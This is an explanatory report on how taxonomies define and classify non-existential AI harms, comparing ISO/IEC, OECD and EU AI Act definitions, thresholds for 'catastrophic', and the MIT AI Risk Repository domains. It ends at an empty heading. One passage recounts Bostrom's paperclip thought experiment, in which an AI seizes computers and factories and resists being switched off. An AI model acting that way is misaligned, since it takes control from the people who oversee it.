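# Non-existential risks from AI to humans and other living beings: how taxonomies classify and compare them

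## What counts as a risk, a harm and an incident

Non-existential risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks whose worst outcome leaves humanity alive and able to recover. Examples include fraud, discrimination, wrongful arrest, lost work, pollution and the suffering of animals. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many non-existential harms have already occurred. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) cites wrongful arrests after flawed facial recognition, deepfakes in elections, and data centres that deplete local supplies of energy and water.

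Researchers, governments and standards bodies sort such cases with taxonomies. A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Without the rules, two people may put the same case in different categories. Before applying the rules, they need to know whether the case is a flaw in a system, a chance of damage, damage that a person has already suffered, or a recorded event, because all of these can be called a "risk" in ordinary English.

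### One case, four terms

The basic terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

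Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The model learned from old records in which doctors often misdiagnosed women's heart attacks as indigestion, so it sometimes ranks a woman with a heart attack far too low. This flaw is the hazard, and it exists from the day the hospital starts using the model, even on days when no woman with a heart attack comes in.

The risk is the possibility that the flaw injures somebody. Suppose that 400 women a year arrive with heart attacks of the kind the model handles badly, and that it misranks 20 of them. Nurses notice 15 of the mistakes. The other five women wait for hours, and one of them suffers lasting damage to her heart. The risk is then about one such injury a year. Now suppose the hospital stops paying nurses to check the ranking. All 20 women wait, and at the same rate four of them suffer lasting damage. The risk is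 four times as large even though the hazard is the same, so nobody can estimate the risk from the model alone.

The harm is the damage to one woman's heart. The incident is the event in which it happened, once somebody has recorded the date, the hospital, the model, the wait and the injury. If nobody connects her injury with the ranking, she has suffered the same harm, but no database will include it.

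ISO/IEC's definition of harm fits physical products better than hiring software, because discrimination and loss of privacy don't directly damage health or property. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* carries the text of a draft European standard, out for comment since May 2026, that supports the European Union's AI Act. The draft keeps the two-part idea of risk (probability and severity) but applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is narrower on property and the environment, where it counts damage only if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. A polluted river that affects none of these would be a harm under ISO/IEC's definition but not under the draft.

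### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

For AI in particular, the main definitions are those of the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, in their wording, is an event or series of events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

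- injury or harm to the health of people;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition covers more than it seems to. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, hate speech and disinformation under rights, and financial loss under property. Development alone can meet the definition, since a company that trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. Neither this definition nor ISO/IEC's mentions animals, so they count only as property or as part of the environment.

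A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious", and add that many small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

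The OECD uses "hazard" differently from engineers. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a serious AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Near misses therefore count as hazards. If a model puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue and a nurse spots the mistake, an engineer would say that the hazard is the flaw in the model and that the nurse averted the harm. Under the OECD's definition, the episode itself is a hazard.

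These definitions have not changed so far. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the wording for incidents and hazards and builds a reporting form on it with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Change is more likely to come from ISO and IEC, which are turning that form into an international standard at the OECD's request, with a target date of October 2027. The working draft, which Garris edits and presents in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. The AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, which the draft European standard reproduces.

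Applied to the hospital, the three definitions come apart:

| What happens | OECD | ISO/IEC 25870 working draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed model is running, but no heart-attack patient has come in | Serious hazard | No event yet, so no incident | Not a serious incident |
| A nurse catches a misranked heart attack in time | Serious hazard | Incident | Not a serious incident |
| A patient waits in pain for hours, then recovers fully | Incident | Incident | Serious only if the wait counts as serious harm to health |
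| The model ranks women below men with the same symptoms, in breach of EU equality law, but delays nobody's treatment | Incident, or serious incident if the breach is serious | Incident | Serious incident |
| A patient dies because of the wait | Serious incident | Incident | Serious incident |

Whether the equality-law case counts as a serious incident can depend on which definition is used. The OECD's definition includes a breach of rights only if the breach is serious, while the Act's wording covers any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Two authorities using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the same hospital and report different numbers of serious incidents.

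The phrase "directly or indirectly" is meant to cover injuries that involve the model even when a nurse or doctor made the final decision. On the OECD's form, the reporter then chooses how the system relates to the event, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error.

From here on, "hazard" means a source of possible harm, as it does in engineering, and "incident" means a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. "Harm" means damage that has occurred, although Perset and Aranda also use the word for potential harm.

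### Lists that mix the levels

Published lists of AI risks often mix these levels. A list may include "biased training data", "discrimination" and "lost job" as separate risks, even though all three can be part of the same chain of events. For example, an employer buys a model trained on biased appraisals, the model gives older workers low scores, and one of them loses her job. This case involves one hazard, the biased data, and two harms, one to her right to equal treatment and one to her livelihood, but anyone counting the list's entries would count three risks. Merging the entries would be no better, because biased data can also lead to a hospital patient being injured, and people also lose jobs to automation where no data is biased.

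*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is careful work, but it has the same problem. It describes the middle level of its classification as "hazards or harms". The categories on the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, include governance failure (a background cause), AI with dangerous capabilities (a hazard) and a decline in employment quality (a harm). This is partly because Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, to avoid imposing their own interpretation, so the collection repeats the confusion in its sources. They themselves complain that a name like "privacy" refers to different harms in different papers.

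Mixing hazards and harms in one list causes the most trouble when somebody tries to rate the entries. A rater can judge how bad it is for a worker to lose her job, but can't judge how bad biased training data is without knowing what it leads to, and for whom. Whoever compiles the list can usually fix such an entry by writing out the chain from hazard to event to harm and naming who is harmed. The draft European standard hosted by iTeh Standards has an annex on a similar chain, from hazard through risk scenario and hazardous situation to harm.

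### What could happen and what did happen

A risk repository draws on documents to list what could happen, while an incident database draws on reports of events to list what did happen. The MIT repository, for instance, holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. "Unequal performance across groups" belongs in a repository, while the case of the woman whose heart attack the model misclassified as indigestion belongs in an incident database.

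The word "incident" was chosen deliberately for such records. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that the AI Incident Database grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet whose contents had no name. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

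Counts from risk repositories and incident databases are not comparable. A thousand entries in a repository show how often authors have written about risks, and the same danger may appear under many names. Counting is also difficult in incident databases, because one event can generate many news stories. Abercrombie and colleagues used a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more reports.

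A harm may be missing from an incident database because it does not occur, or because nobody who suffers it knows that an AI system played a part. Companies also have little reason to report harms. Abercrombie and colleagues note that, where no law or reporting standard compels them, developers and deployers who admit to problems only increase their legal and financial exposure. A risk repository can list a danger before it has harmed anyone. The two kinds of source overlap a little in practice, since the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news outlets, includes hazards as well as incidents.

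### Two meanings of "domain"

"Domain" can mean a kind of hazard or harm, such as privacy or misinformation, or an area of the economy. Slattery and colleagues use it for kinds of risk, while Abercrombie and colleagues write of the health and financial domains. The OECD's form does not use the word and has separate fields for harm type (physical, psychological, reputational and so on) and industry.

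Classifying cases by economic area groups them differently from classifying them by kind of harm. An injury to a heart patient and a leak of a patient's file both happen in healthcare, but the injury is a physical harm and the leak is a loss of privacy. The leaked file has more in common with a leaked bank statement. From here on, "domain" means the kind of hazard or harm, and "sector" means the economic area.

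### Who classifies, and what they decide

The word "serious" matters so much because regulators need to know when an event obliges somebody to act. Definitions alone give them limited help with this. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination, and they propose a framework for doing so. In the United States, *AI Incident Management* describes plans by NIST, the national standards institute, for separate work on cyberattacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction that cause harm. A responder would then have to classify an incident before knowing which guidance to follow.

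Developers decide whether a system is fit to release and what to fix first. The draft European standard requires providers to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. ISO/IEC gives more guidance on what to fix first, putting safer design ahead of protective devices and information for users last. Under that order, the hospital's supplier should retrain the model, then add an alarm for suspicious rankings, and then put a warning in the manual.

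Auditors use the categories to decide what to test. An auditor whose checklist omits unequal performance across groups could easily pass the hospital's model on its average accuracy. Insurers need to price policies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 article on incident reporting in the United States, lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. A record of events and losses is presumably more useful for this than a list of possibilities, but even with a good record, insurers can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many systems are in use.

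Researchers use taxonomies to find gaps and choose what to study next. Slattery and colleagues cite the welfare and rights of AI systems as an example of a neglected area, which accounted for less than 1% of the risks in their collection as of March 2025. That figure measures attention in the literature, so it doesn't show whether the subject deserves more. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote their taxonomy in plain terms so that citizens, journalists and campaign groups could recognise and report harms.

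## When a harm counts as existential

Most AI harms, including those at the hospital that misranks heart attacks, are far too small to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The harms that are hard to classify are very large ones that humanity would probably survive, and smaller ones that might together cause a collapse.

### Bostrom's grid and Ord's definition

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, and his colleague Toby Ord credits him with it in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes Bostrom's main definition, in which the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom changed the wording to specify *premature* extinction and the loss of potential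 for *desirable* development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe that matters for decisions. The word "desirable" presumably extends the definition to futures where people survive for a very long time in conditions that nobody would want.

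Bostrom also classified risks in a grid by scope and severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reproduces a version with five scopes and three severities. An "endurable" harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin anyone's quality of life, while a "crushing" one kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. The scopes and severities below are Bostrom's, and the AI examples are illustrations.

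| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A navigation app picks a slightly slower street | A lender's model wrongly refuses a loan | A misranked patient dies |
| A place or group | Traffic lights in one city run a second late | A faulty system cuts a region's power for a day | An army uses AI to carry out a genocide |
| The whole world | Electricity costs everyone a few cents more | AI-driven fraud disrupts banking everywhere for a year | A world dictatorship falls after 20 years |
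| Many generations | A minor dialect dies out a little sooner | Living standards stay lower for a century | A world dictatorship falls after 300 years |
| Almost all future generations | One species of moss disappears | Many animal species disappear while humans live on | Humanity dies out, or a world dictatorship never ends |

Only harms in the bottom right cell of Bostrom's grid count as existential. In the 2008 version, which Torres discusses, Bostrom used "transgenerational" for harm to all future generations. The later version has separate rows for harm to many generations and harm to almost all of them, so a 300-year dictatorship no longer shares a row with a permanent one.

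*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would do that, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages "for humanity or the natural world", though he thinks they would be terrible.

Neither definition sets a threshold number of deaths. A permanent dictatorship could therefore count as existential even if it killed no one in its first year, and a war that killed hundreds of millions of people might not.

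### Three tests

These definitions give a classifier three things to check: how much of humanity the harm reaches, whether humanity can recover, and whose future counts.

Counting the victims alive today isn't enough for the first of these, because most of the people who would lose by an extinction or a permanent dictatorship have not been born. Greaves instead measures the loss as a fraction of what extinction would cost. In one of the definitions she considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

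E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is how good the future is, and E is its expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. The probabilities are p on the evidence before the event, p_C if the event happened, and p_X if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The left side is the expected loss from the event, the bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of the loss from extinction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

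The choice of α can decide whether a harm counts as existential. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 and extinction would reduce it to 0. An AI-backed regime takes over the world and, given the evidence, has a 70% chance of ruling permanently. A permanent regime would leave a future worth 5, and a temporary one a future worth 90. The expected value after the takeover is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 90 = 30.5, a loss of 69.5. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. If the chance of permanence were only 40%, the loss would be 44, and the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe under either value of α. Nobody can measure these values in practice, but the example shows that two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a harm is existential because they choose different values of α.

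It also shows why recovery is hard to test. Greaves points out that if "existential" required the loss to actually be permanent, nobody living under the regime could ever be certain that the label applied, because the regime might still fall. Using expected value lets people classify the takeover when it happens, but the classification then depends on their evidence, and two people with different evidence can reasonably disagree.

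Greaves's example of a secret lock-in raises a further problem. A dictatorship takes over, and a resistance movement hopes to defeat it. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology makes defeat impossible. If somebody leaked this fact, people would expect a much worse future, but the leak would not be the catastrophe. Greaves's formula avoids this problem because it is based on what an event would cause, not on what learning of it would reveal. A classifier should do the same and date the harm to the takeover.

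"Recovery" in this test means humanity's recovery. Irreversible harm to individuals isn't enough to make a harm existential, because every death would then qualify. A pandemic kills people, and their families may never recover, but it isn't existential if humanity can still rebuild its institutions and keep its prospects.

Definitions of existential risk also differ on whose future counts. Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord of humanity, so the two definitions could classify the same AI outcome differently. Suppose AI systems replace humans and go on to live rich, conscious lives. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Ord's definition, taken literally, would still count it as an existential catastrophe because humanity's potential would be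 gone.

For most work on AI risk, it is practical to define existential harm in terms of humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, does so because most of the literature and public debate do, and adds that this doesn't reduce the moral significance of other sentient beings. The rest of this report uses the same definition, so a "non-existential" harm can still be an enormous loss to animals, and the label is no reason to ignore that loss.

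### Everything on the other side of the line

"Non-existential" covers every harm that is not existential, which includes 14 of the 15 cells in Bostrom's grid. A wrong credit decision, a fatal misdiagnosis, a genocide and a pandemic that kills a hundred million people are grouped together only because humanity could recover from them.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme makes genocide non-existential by definition, because its target is one human group rather than all of humanity, and puts violence on a planetary scale in the less risky category of "catastrophe". The criticism is fair to anyone who reads "non-existential" as "minor", but less fair to Bostrom's grid, where genocide is already as severe as a harm can be and only its scope is smaller. Still, readers who are told only that a harm is non-existential learn almost nothing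 about how bad it is.

This is one reason people add a category of catastrophic harm below the existential line, but they set its lower threshold at very different levels. Two of these thresholds are in American state laws on the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Source | Threshold for "catastrophic" or its nearest equivalent | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
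| SB 53 (2025), and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Deciding which dangers large developers must assess and plan for |
| A 2026 severity scale for AI harms | One million deaths | Rating harms consistently |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's population affected, over a wide area | Separating global disasters from local harms in a survey of risks |

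As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Act was later amended to follow California's law, and California's threshold replaced the original one.

A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, some 16 million times the 50 deaths in the California law. The gap makes sense because the two thresholds have different purposes. Legislators want developers to prepare for attacks, and would be unlikely to exempt one that might kill 500 people. A survey of global risks needs a higher threshold, because a threshold of 50 deaths would put a bad train crash in the same class as a nuclear war.

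The thresholds also count different things. California's SB 53 covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A hiring model that unfairly rejects 50,000 people is therefore not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however much harm it does in total. Grey and Segerie's threshold counts people affected rather than killed. One of their examples is the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive. That is about 3% to 6%, so the flu meets the threshold of a tenth of humanity only if the sick count as well as the dead.

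The term "catastrophic" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer cites a definition or gives a number. A company could truthfully say that its model poses no catastrophic risk in Grey and Segerie's sense, even if California's law required it to plan for a catastrophe.

### How ordinary harms could add up

The tests so far apply to each harm separately. Kasirzadeh argues that this can miss a way AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and she distinguishes two hypotheses.

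On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large event caused by a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities. The main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers and factories because they help with the task, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier. Because the world's markets, power grids and communications are closely connected, the AI can reach all the parts it needs, and nothing in the system counteracts it strongly enough to stop it.

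On the accumulative hypothesis, there is no single powerful AI. Many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse that it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, and the process has roughly five steps:

1. Different AI systems do local damage. Deepfakes fill public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments use AI for mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
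2. The damage spreads to neighbouring parts of society, though not everywhere at once. Lost jobs and concentrated ownership of AI leave the richest 0.1% with over 70% of the world's wealth, while political resistance keeps governments from paying for an adequate basic income.
3. The harms make one another worse. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
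4. Society becomes less able to correct itself. People no longer agree on which sources to believe, and rival economic blocs have stopped cooperating.
5. A shock arrives. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and financial markets crash. Disinformation gets in the way of restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the scenario, the attack may end modern civilisation. The same attack would presumably cause a terrible few weeks in a society with working markets, trusted news and governments that cooperate, so the difference must come from the state of the society it hits.

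Classifying harms one by one misses their combined effect. A deepfake, a stolen identity and a lost job each pass the recovery test easily, and each one would still pass if there were a million like it. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

It doesn't follow that each deepfake is an existential harm. Greaves discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which helping somebody across the road leads, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She suggests that it would be odd to call the help a catastrophe, and more natural to say that a benign event caused one. A deepfake is not benign and its effects on trust are easier to foresee, but the distinction between causing a catastrophe and being one is still useful. The deepfake belongs with the non-existential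 harms, and its contribution to a possible collapse needs a separate entry.

Researchers call such contributions existential risk factors. As an interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books put it to Ord, a risk factor won't end humanity itself but could make people much more susceptible to things that would. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish the hazard from vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let it do existential damage, and from exposure, which is the extent to which the hazard meets those weaknesses. They argue that vulnerabilities and exposure may contribute most to the collapse of a complex system such as civilisation. Some vulnerabilities come from the nature of human beings or their place in the universe. Others come from a failure to act, such as never building a backup for the power grid, or from badly chosen actions, such as connecting every backup to the same faulty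 software.

Risk factors are difficult to add up. Suppose five stresses together create a 2% chance of collapse, and removing any one of them brings the chance close to zero. Each stress then seems responsible for the full 2%. Anyone who adds the five figures gets 10%, five times the real risk. If five ministries each worked on a different stress, each could honestly claim credit for preventing the whole 2%. It is safer to estimate the risk from the combination, and then how much each remedy would change it.

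Kasirzadeh also proposes different kinds of oversight for her two hypotheses. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans, much as governments try to control nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she wants many bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, the way financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

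### Is accumulation really existential risk?

Ord would not accept the accumulative hypothesis as it stands. Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", which excludes a combination of events that is bad in total. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because her hypothesis includes a triggering event. The cyberattack in the 2040 scenario could well be the decisive event in Ord's sense, and the earlier harms would then be risk factors for it. Ord and Kasirzadeh would classify these harms differently, but both would have reason to reduce them.

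A more serious problem is that the hypothesis is hard to test. Almost any social problem can weaken society a little, and if no collapse follows, a defender can always reply that the damage has not reached the threshold yet. Kasirzadeh says such thresholds matter but leaves their values for other work. Without those values, "existential" could cover every harm that AI does, and the term would no longer help to classify harms.

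The evidence for permanence is thin as well. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in global dysfunction, with irreversible collapse as a possibility, but she doesn't show why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that found an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, because societies did recover from its worst disruption.

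Humanity's long survival doesn't rule out an existential harm from AI. In the 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours, Ord argues that the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids must be low because humans have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. There is no such record for human-made dangers. Societies that depend on AI for electricity, news and money have existed for a few years at most, if any exist yet.

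Kasirzadeh responds to the charge of untestability by arguing that the complexity of the interactions is a reason to study them. She proposes monitoring for early warning signs and simulating how the harms reinforce each other. She acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, and her scenario uses only those that could affect whole systems. She also mentions a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which would not require proof that the damage is permanent.

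Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike using "existential" for cases that don't obviously concern anyone's existence. She notes one possible reply, which is that the term does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity. That reply would justify including a permanent collapse, whatever its cause, but not each small harm along the way.

The weaker version seems the better starting point for a taxonomy. The taxonomy can record an ordinary harm as non-existential and also mark it as a risk factor if somebody can describe how it weakens a particular system, such as public trust in election results, and what evidence would show that the system had recovered. Otherwise, the link to existential risk is only a guess. Because this method records each harm separately, somebody also has to examine how the harms combine.

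### Four cases

**A pandemic kills 100 million people.** Suppose terrorists build the pathogen with expert-level help from an AI model, and the pandemic reaches every continent and kills about 1.2% of humanity. The death toll is far above the California threshold and a hundred times the million-death level. It is less than a tenth of humanity, but the pandemic could easily affect that many people. Humanity would very probably recover, as it did after the 1918 flu, which may have killed as many people out of a much smaller population. The pandemic is therefore catastrophic but not existential.

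A pandemic that is not itself an existential catastrophe could still be a risk factor for one. Maheshwari observes in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that a pandemic alone may not end humanity's long-term future, but could bring about a permanent collapse when combined with failures to deal with other risks. If the pandemic raised the chance of such a collapse from 0.1% to 0.6%, the expected loss would be about half a percent of the future's value, far below Greaves's 50% or 90%. That increase would still be a very good reason to prevent pandemics, even apart from the deaths.

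The classification applies to this outcome, not the pathogen, since a deadlier version of the pathogen might kill everyone. Engineered pandemics can therefore count as an existential risk, even though a pandemic that humanity survives is not an existential harm.

A worldwide dictatorship would affect everyone alive and put humanity's own future at stake, so whether it counts as existential depends on whether people could ever get rid of it. Earlier dictatorships ended when rulers died, armies changed sides, neighbours invaded or the economy failed. A world regime would have no neighbours, and if AI systems did the work of its soldiers, officials and police, there might be nobody left to change sides. The assessment therefore depends on which of the usual ways out remain open. A regime that still needs millions of people to cooperate is probably non-existential, however cruel it is. It is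 much closer to being existential if it needs nobody's cooperation and can pass on power without a struggle. Lasting a long time is not enough to make a regime existential, because even a thousand years would be short compared with the future humanity might have.

**Humans gradually lose influence.** Companies, courts and governments hand decisions over to AI systems one at a time, usually because the systems decide faster or better. Nobody is killed, and many people may be better off. Grey and Segerie list several parts of this process among accumulative risks, including concentrated power, growing dependence on AI for thinking, and the freezing of current values before they can improve.

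Here it is hard even to say what humanity has lost. If people could take the decisions back but prefer not to, their potential is largely intact, and the change is non-existential. An assessor can check, for example, whether engineers can still run the grid by hand, whether voters can overrule an automated policy, and whether a country that withdraws from the arrangement can still feed itself. If the answers are all no and will stay that way, humanity has permanently lost control of its future. Even then, someone who measures value by welfare may be content if the AI systems run things well for people, while someone who understands potential as the freedom to choose a future will say that it is gone. Grey and Segerie also describe a milder possibility, in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. That seems non-existential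 as long as they can find new purposes or set limits on AI.

A slow loss may become existential without any single day marking the change, and by the time the change is clear, it may be too late to act. An assessor does better to record which options for recovery have been lost than to wait until the harm is clearly existential.

If AI-driven mining and farming destroyed habitats across the world and thousands of animal species died out while humans survived, the harm would not count as existential. It would be global and about as permanent as a harm can be, but the existence and potential at stake would be those of other species. Ord excludes new dark ages for the natural world from his subject, and Bostrom's "intelligent life" would have to be stretched to include frogs and beetles.

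Greaves's reasons for treating human extinction as a special case are that humans have a greater capacity for well-being than individuals of most other species, and that only humans have a realistic chance of settling parts of the universe beyond Earth. She adds that making this comparison does not belittle conservation. She also notes that some people think an early end to humanity would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Counting species cannot settle these disagreements because they are about value.

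The same event could become existential through its effects on people. If the loss of pollinators and fisheries permanently reduced the number of people the Earth could feed to a small fraction of today's population, it would resemble one of Greaves's examples, in which extreme climate change does this without bringing human extinction closer. The classifier should then make separate entries for the harm to the animals and the threat to humanity's future, so that the animals are not recorded only as a means of feeding people.

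## Sorting harms into domains

People who classify non-existential harms usually compare a description of each harm with the definitions of a fixed set of domains and pick the closest. Two careful people can still file the same fraud under different domains, such as "manipulation", "financial loss" or "disinformation", depending on which set they use and how they interpret its definitions.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, the largest attempt at a common set of domains. Because it draws on many earlier frameworks, its domains reflect how a large part of the field has divided the subject.

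### Building the MIT repository

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined terms for AI, for risk or harm, and for frameworks or taxonomies. With papers found through citations and experts, they had 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened them using ASReview, a program that learns from each accepted or rejected paper and ranks the rest by likely relevance. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant papers. When they reached it, one of the four papers they already knew to be essential was still several thousand places down the list. After they switched to a different learning model, it appeared within the first two records. They screened 7,945 records in total, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

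Experts and readers have since recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover more than one sector, so even a good, detailed taxonomy of harms from medical AI could not contribute its categories. The team also left out lists about a single kind of risk and anything not in English.

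Five of the authors then copied out every category and subcategory of risk, which produced 1,725 entries. The team sorted these using best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers try to code everything with an existing taxonomy and change it wherever it fails. They started from six areas of risk that Weidinger and colleagues had proposed for language models in 2022, and revised them in three rounds.

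1. One author coded a sample of 100 risks and found no place for the failures and limitations of AI systems, for attacks on those systems, or for races between developers. The team added a seventh area and several subcategories, including governance failure.
2. After another 100 risks, they reworded the categories to cover AI in general and added a place for the welfare of AI systems. Lethal autonomous weapons, which had briefly had their own subcategory, lost it.
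3. After coding the remaining 577, they split AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems that merely have dangerous capabilities.

That left seven domains and 23 subdomains. The collection later more than doubled, from about 770 risks in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The scheme needed only one more subdomain to classify the new risks, for those that arise when several AI systems interact. This is some evidence that the domains cover the field, but almost any risk could fit into categories as broad as "lack of capability or robustness".

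Slattery and colleagues could assign 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) to a domain. The other 219 gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. One source, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The shares below are percentages of the risks that the team could code, not of harms that have occurred.

| Domain | Subdomains | A concrete harm | Share |
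|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | A bank's model refuses a woman a mortgage because of her ethnicity | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | Samsung employees use ChatGPT for coding and leak confidential company information | 13% |
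| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, and a patient poisons himself | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A man makes a fake sexual video of a colleague and blackmails her | 16% |
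| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | A man in a mental health crisis relies on a chatbot instead of a doctor and gets worse | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | An illustrator loses her income because clients buy AI imitations of her style | 19% |
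| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Self-driving cars with different habits block an ambulance, and the patient dies | 26% |

The Samsung leak happened, while the ambulance example is hypothetical, but Slattery and colleagues cite a test that makes it plausible. In that test, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing it.

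The median document in the collection covers eight of the repository's 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A company that uses a single published framework as its checklist will therefore probably miss most of the subdomains.

In the published paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud. The two numbers are swapped on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. Anyone recording a code should therefore include its name, because "4.2" alone could refer to either category.

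### A separate taxonomy for causes

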